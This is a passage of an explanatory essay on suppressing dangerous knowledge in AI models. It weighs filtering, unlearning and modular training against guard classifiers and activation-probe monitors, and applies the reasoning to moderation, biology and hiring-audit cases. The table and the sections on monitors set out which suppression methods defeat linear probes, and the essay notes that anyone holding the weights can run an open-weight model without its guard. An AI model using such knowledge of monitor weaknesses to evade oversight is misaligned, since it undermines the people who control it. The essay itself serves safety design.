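Suppose, with made-up numbers, that misuse would cause 1,000,000 units of harm and that legitimate users would lose 100 units if the knowledge were removed. If an open-weight model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misuse and removal halves it, expected harm falls by 0.0005 × 1,000,000 = 500 units, so removal is worthwhile. If the developer instead keeps the same model on its own servers, with a monitor that stops 95% of misuse, the chance of misuse is already down to 1 in 20,000. Halving that reduces expected harm by only 25 units, which is less than the 100 that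 legitimate users lose.

Nobody knows these probabilities well for a real catastrophe, and changing one by a factor of ten can reverse the answer. The rule is still useful because it shows which facts matter. For example, if attackers can download an equally capable unfiltered model, removing the knowledge from one more model hardly changes the chance of harm. And if removal mostly affects people who had no other source of help, counting users underestimates B.

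### A suppressed model beside a guard model

A common compromise is to suppress dangerous knowledge or behavior in the main model and leave recognition to a guard model, which only has to output a verdict. The main model then doesn't need to judge every request.

Developers usually build a guard from a general pretrained model. They write rules for what to allow and what to block, collect or generate examples of both, and fine-tune the model to tell them apart. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes such guards. One rule allows help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons. The first version of Anthropic's guards cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

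The guard therefore depends on models that still have the knowledge. If a developer builds the guard from a model trained on heavily filtered text, it starts with the same gaps as that model, and fine-tuning may repair only some of them.

Testing a classifier also requires harmful examples. Chen and colleagues tested their weapons classifiers on harmful documents they generated with a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had trained to be helpful but not to refuse. A developer that suppressed the knowledge in all its models would have to get such examples from human experts or another company.

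### Monitors that read the main model's activations

Running a second language model as a guard on every request takes a lot of compute. If the guard is about as capable as the main model, it can double the compute needed. An activation monitor needs less because it is a probe that reads activations the main model has already computed.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed such monitors to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro with written instructions, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. They also built a combined system that uses the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high, and sends uncertain cases to a language model. This system made fewer errors than either part alone while using the language model for less than 10% of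 requests, although the margins of error were wide. Google has since put misuse probes into its public Gemini service.

Anthropic's newer system also starts with a probe, which reads Claude's activations in every conversation and passes suspicious conversations to a stronger classifier. The system refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of use. It adds about 1% to computing costs, compared with 23.7% for the first version. In preliminary tests on an open-weight Gemma model, *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) found that activation probes outperformed dedicated guard models and larger language models acting as monitors.

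Unlike a separate guard, an activation monitor works only if the main model represents the concept. The table gives the likely effect of several kinds of suppression, inferred from how each one works. No study has compared them all.

| Suppression of the main model | Separate guard model | Monitor on the main model's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Unaffected | Should mostly keep working, as Latent Guard did |
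| Filtering out a technical subject | Unaffected if its own base model kept the subject | May detect the subject but miss the danger within it |
| Unlearning in a few middle layers | Unaffected | Can still read the earlier layers |
| Linear erasure at every layer | Unaffected | A linear monitor fails |

The second row matters most in computer security, a field that Kramár and colleagues chose partly because harmful requests closely resemble valuable defensive ones.

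Circuit breaking conflicts more directly with linear probes. O'Brien and colleagues describe its aim as scrambling the activations until all linearly encoded information about harmful text is gone, and a linear probe depends on that information. A developer who wants both safeguards could attach the probe to a layer before the scrambling, or use a separate guard.

Neither kind of guard protects an open-weight model from someone determined to misuse it, because that person can run the model without the guard. The strongest case for keeping knowledge in a general model therefore usually depends on the developer controlling access to the model.

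### A fuller model for trusted users

Developers can also give vetted users knowledge that they withhold from everyone else, which reduces the loss B in the rule above. Suppose most legitimate users of the monitored model can get a fuller version, so their loss falls from 100 to 10. Removing the knowledge from the public version gains 25, so it is now worthwhile.

Training a separate large model for each combination of sensitive subjects would be far too expensive. Four subjects, each present or absent, give 2⁴ = 16 possible models. Roland and colleagues' modular method produces all 16 from one training run, because the developer can delete the module for any subject.

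Roland and colleagues also tested a simpler approach, which starts with a filtered model and trains a small add-on for each sensitive subject. It worked about as well as the modular model for one subject at a time, but performance fell in every subject when they switched on all the add-ons together. The modular model combined its subjects without that loss, which would matter to a laboratory that needs both virology and computer security. The researchers have not yet worked out how best to train the modular model to follow instructions, which a usable assistant would need to do.

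O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the knowledge outside the model. A developer could give a filtered model access to a database of sensitive documents, but only when a trusted user asks. The developer could withdraw that access at any time and update the documents without retraining. However, the model has to find the right document first, which is easy when a request names a dangerous organism but much harder when a moderator pastes in an ordinary-looking post without knowing that it contains a code word.

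Trusted access has its own risks. In its report on safeguards against weapons misuse, Anthropic says attackers could still exploit exemptions for trusted users, though it considers this unlikely. Vetting can also exclude people with good reasons for wanting access. A national laboratory can prove who it is more easily than a volunteer moderator or a teacher preparing a lesson on propaganda. Vetting has to happen in advance, because a security team can't wait a week for approval during an attack.

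### What developers say they do

Developers of biological models often filter their training data, which Maiwald and colleagues describe as the preferred safeguard in their field. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes plants and animals. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out many viral proteins.

OpenAI has hinted that it filtered the training data for the closed GPT-4o as well as for its open-weight model, according to Fortune (2025). Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies reveal little about their training data because of competition and concern over copyright. Her 2025 paper found that none of the leading developers who mentioned filtering had said precisely what they removed or how they tested the result.

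Anthropic has published more research on removing knowledge than evidence that it uses these methods. Chen and colleagues' filtering study was an experiment, and the company writes in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used the modular method in any production model and may never do so. Its published safeguards for Claude rely on refusal training and on classifiers that monitor conversations. Amodei nevertheless mentions modular training as a promising safeguard for open-weight models, where monitoring helps least.

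Developers and researchers are more skeptical of unlearning. Chen and colleagues write that, with existing methods, it can be hard to remove harmful content without damaging other abilities. In Roland and colleagues' tests, a model treated with an unlearning method called MaxEnt recovered almost all the removed knowledge after further training on that knowledge. Barez and colleagues think unlearning is best suited to removing specific personal data and can only be one part of a larger system for addressing dangerous capabilities.

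A company's position on open weights doesn't always match its products. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed an industry letter supporting open-weight AI, although most of their models are closed. Anthropic had not signed it.

### A hate speech moderation service

A moderation service should keep the knowledge in its model. It runs the model on its own servers, where outsiders can't alter it, and users see only a label and perhaps an explanation. The obvious misuse is writing abuse, which people can easily do without a model. O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis about propensities also suggests that removing toxic text would give little lasting protection.

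Filtering would make the service worse at its main task. Suppose it checks a million posts a day, 10,000 of them hateful, and a model trained on filtered text catches 76% of the hateful posts instead of 80%. The service would then miss 400 more hateful posts a day. A large share of these would probably be coded posts, because recognizing them depends most on knowledge that a filter might remove.

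If the platform also offers a public chatbot, it can detoxify the chatbot and leave the moderation model unchanged. If it can afford only one model, it should prefer methods that change what the model writes over methods that erase its internal representations of harmful concepts, then test the result on coded and reclaimed language. Keeping the moderation model closed also helps, because people with a copy could privately test abusive posts until one got past it.

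### An open-weight biology assistant

The same reasoning favors removal for an open-weight assistant that helps students and laboratory workers with general biology. Its developer can't monitor or recall it, and the worst misuse could kill a great many people. The most dangerous knowledge is also specialized, so most users would rarely miss it. The few who need it, such as biosafety officers, could use a model that retains it and runs on a developer's servers.

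The developer should remove only as much knowledge as the danger requires, so that a farmer asking about a dead cow still gets useful advice. The model should admit that it lacks reliable knowledge of any subject the developer removes. Rathi and Radford's refusal experiment suggests that a model can learn to do this if the developer removes the specialized terms thoroughly.

Filtering alone would not make the release safe. Maiwald and colleagues cite a study in which training Evo 2 further on the excluded viral genomes improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities. The developer would still need to check how easily someone could restore the knowledge and whether other open models already provide it.

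The answer changes for an assistant meant to design vaccines against dangerous viruses. Removing its knowledge of virology would defeat its purpose, and publishing the full model would give that knowledge to everyone. Restricting access is probably better, even though it gives up the benefits of open weights.

### A hiring-bias audit

An audit of a hiring system involves two tasks with different needs. The screening model decides whom to interview, and the auditor checks those decisions for discrimination, possibly using another model.

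Race and gender should not influence a model that screens applicants, so suppressing its representations of them can be worthwhile, as it was in Karvonen and Marks' tests. The aim is to stop the model from using the information, rather than to hide it from an attacker. The auditor still needs records of applicants' race and gender, because without them the company can't reliably measure whether the suppression worked.

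The auditor's model needs cultural knowledge as well. To write paired résumés like those in Karvonen and Marks' tests, it has to know which names, colleges and clubs signal race or gender. It also has to recognize accidental signals, such as a career gap that appears in only one résumé of a pair. A model that avoids the subject of race would write poor tests and could miss discriminatory wording in a manager's notes.

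Someone could use this knowledge to design a system that discriminates through proxies. But employers can find such proxies without a language model, and an auditor who can't identify them may wrongly clear a biased system. So the company should suppress race and gender only in the screening model, and only if an audit with the full records shows that this reduces unequal treatment.
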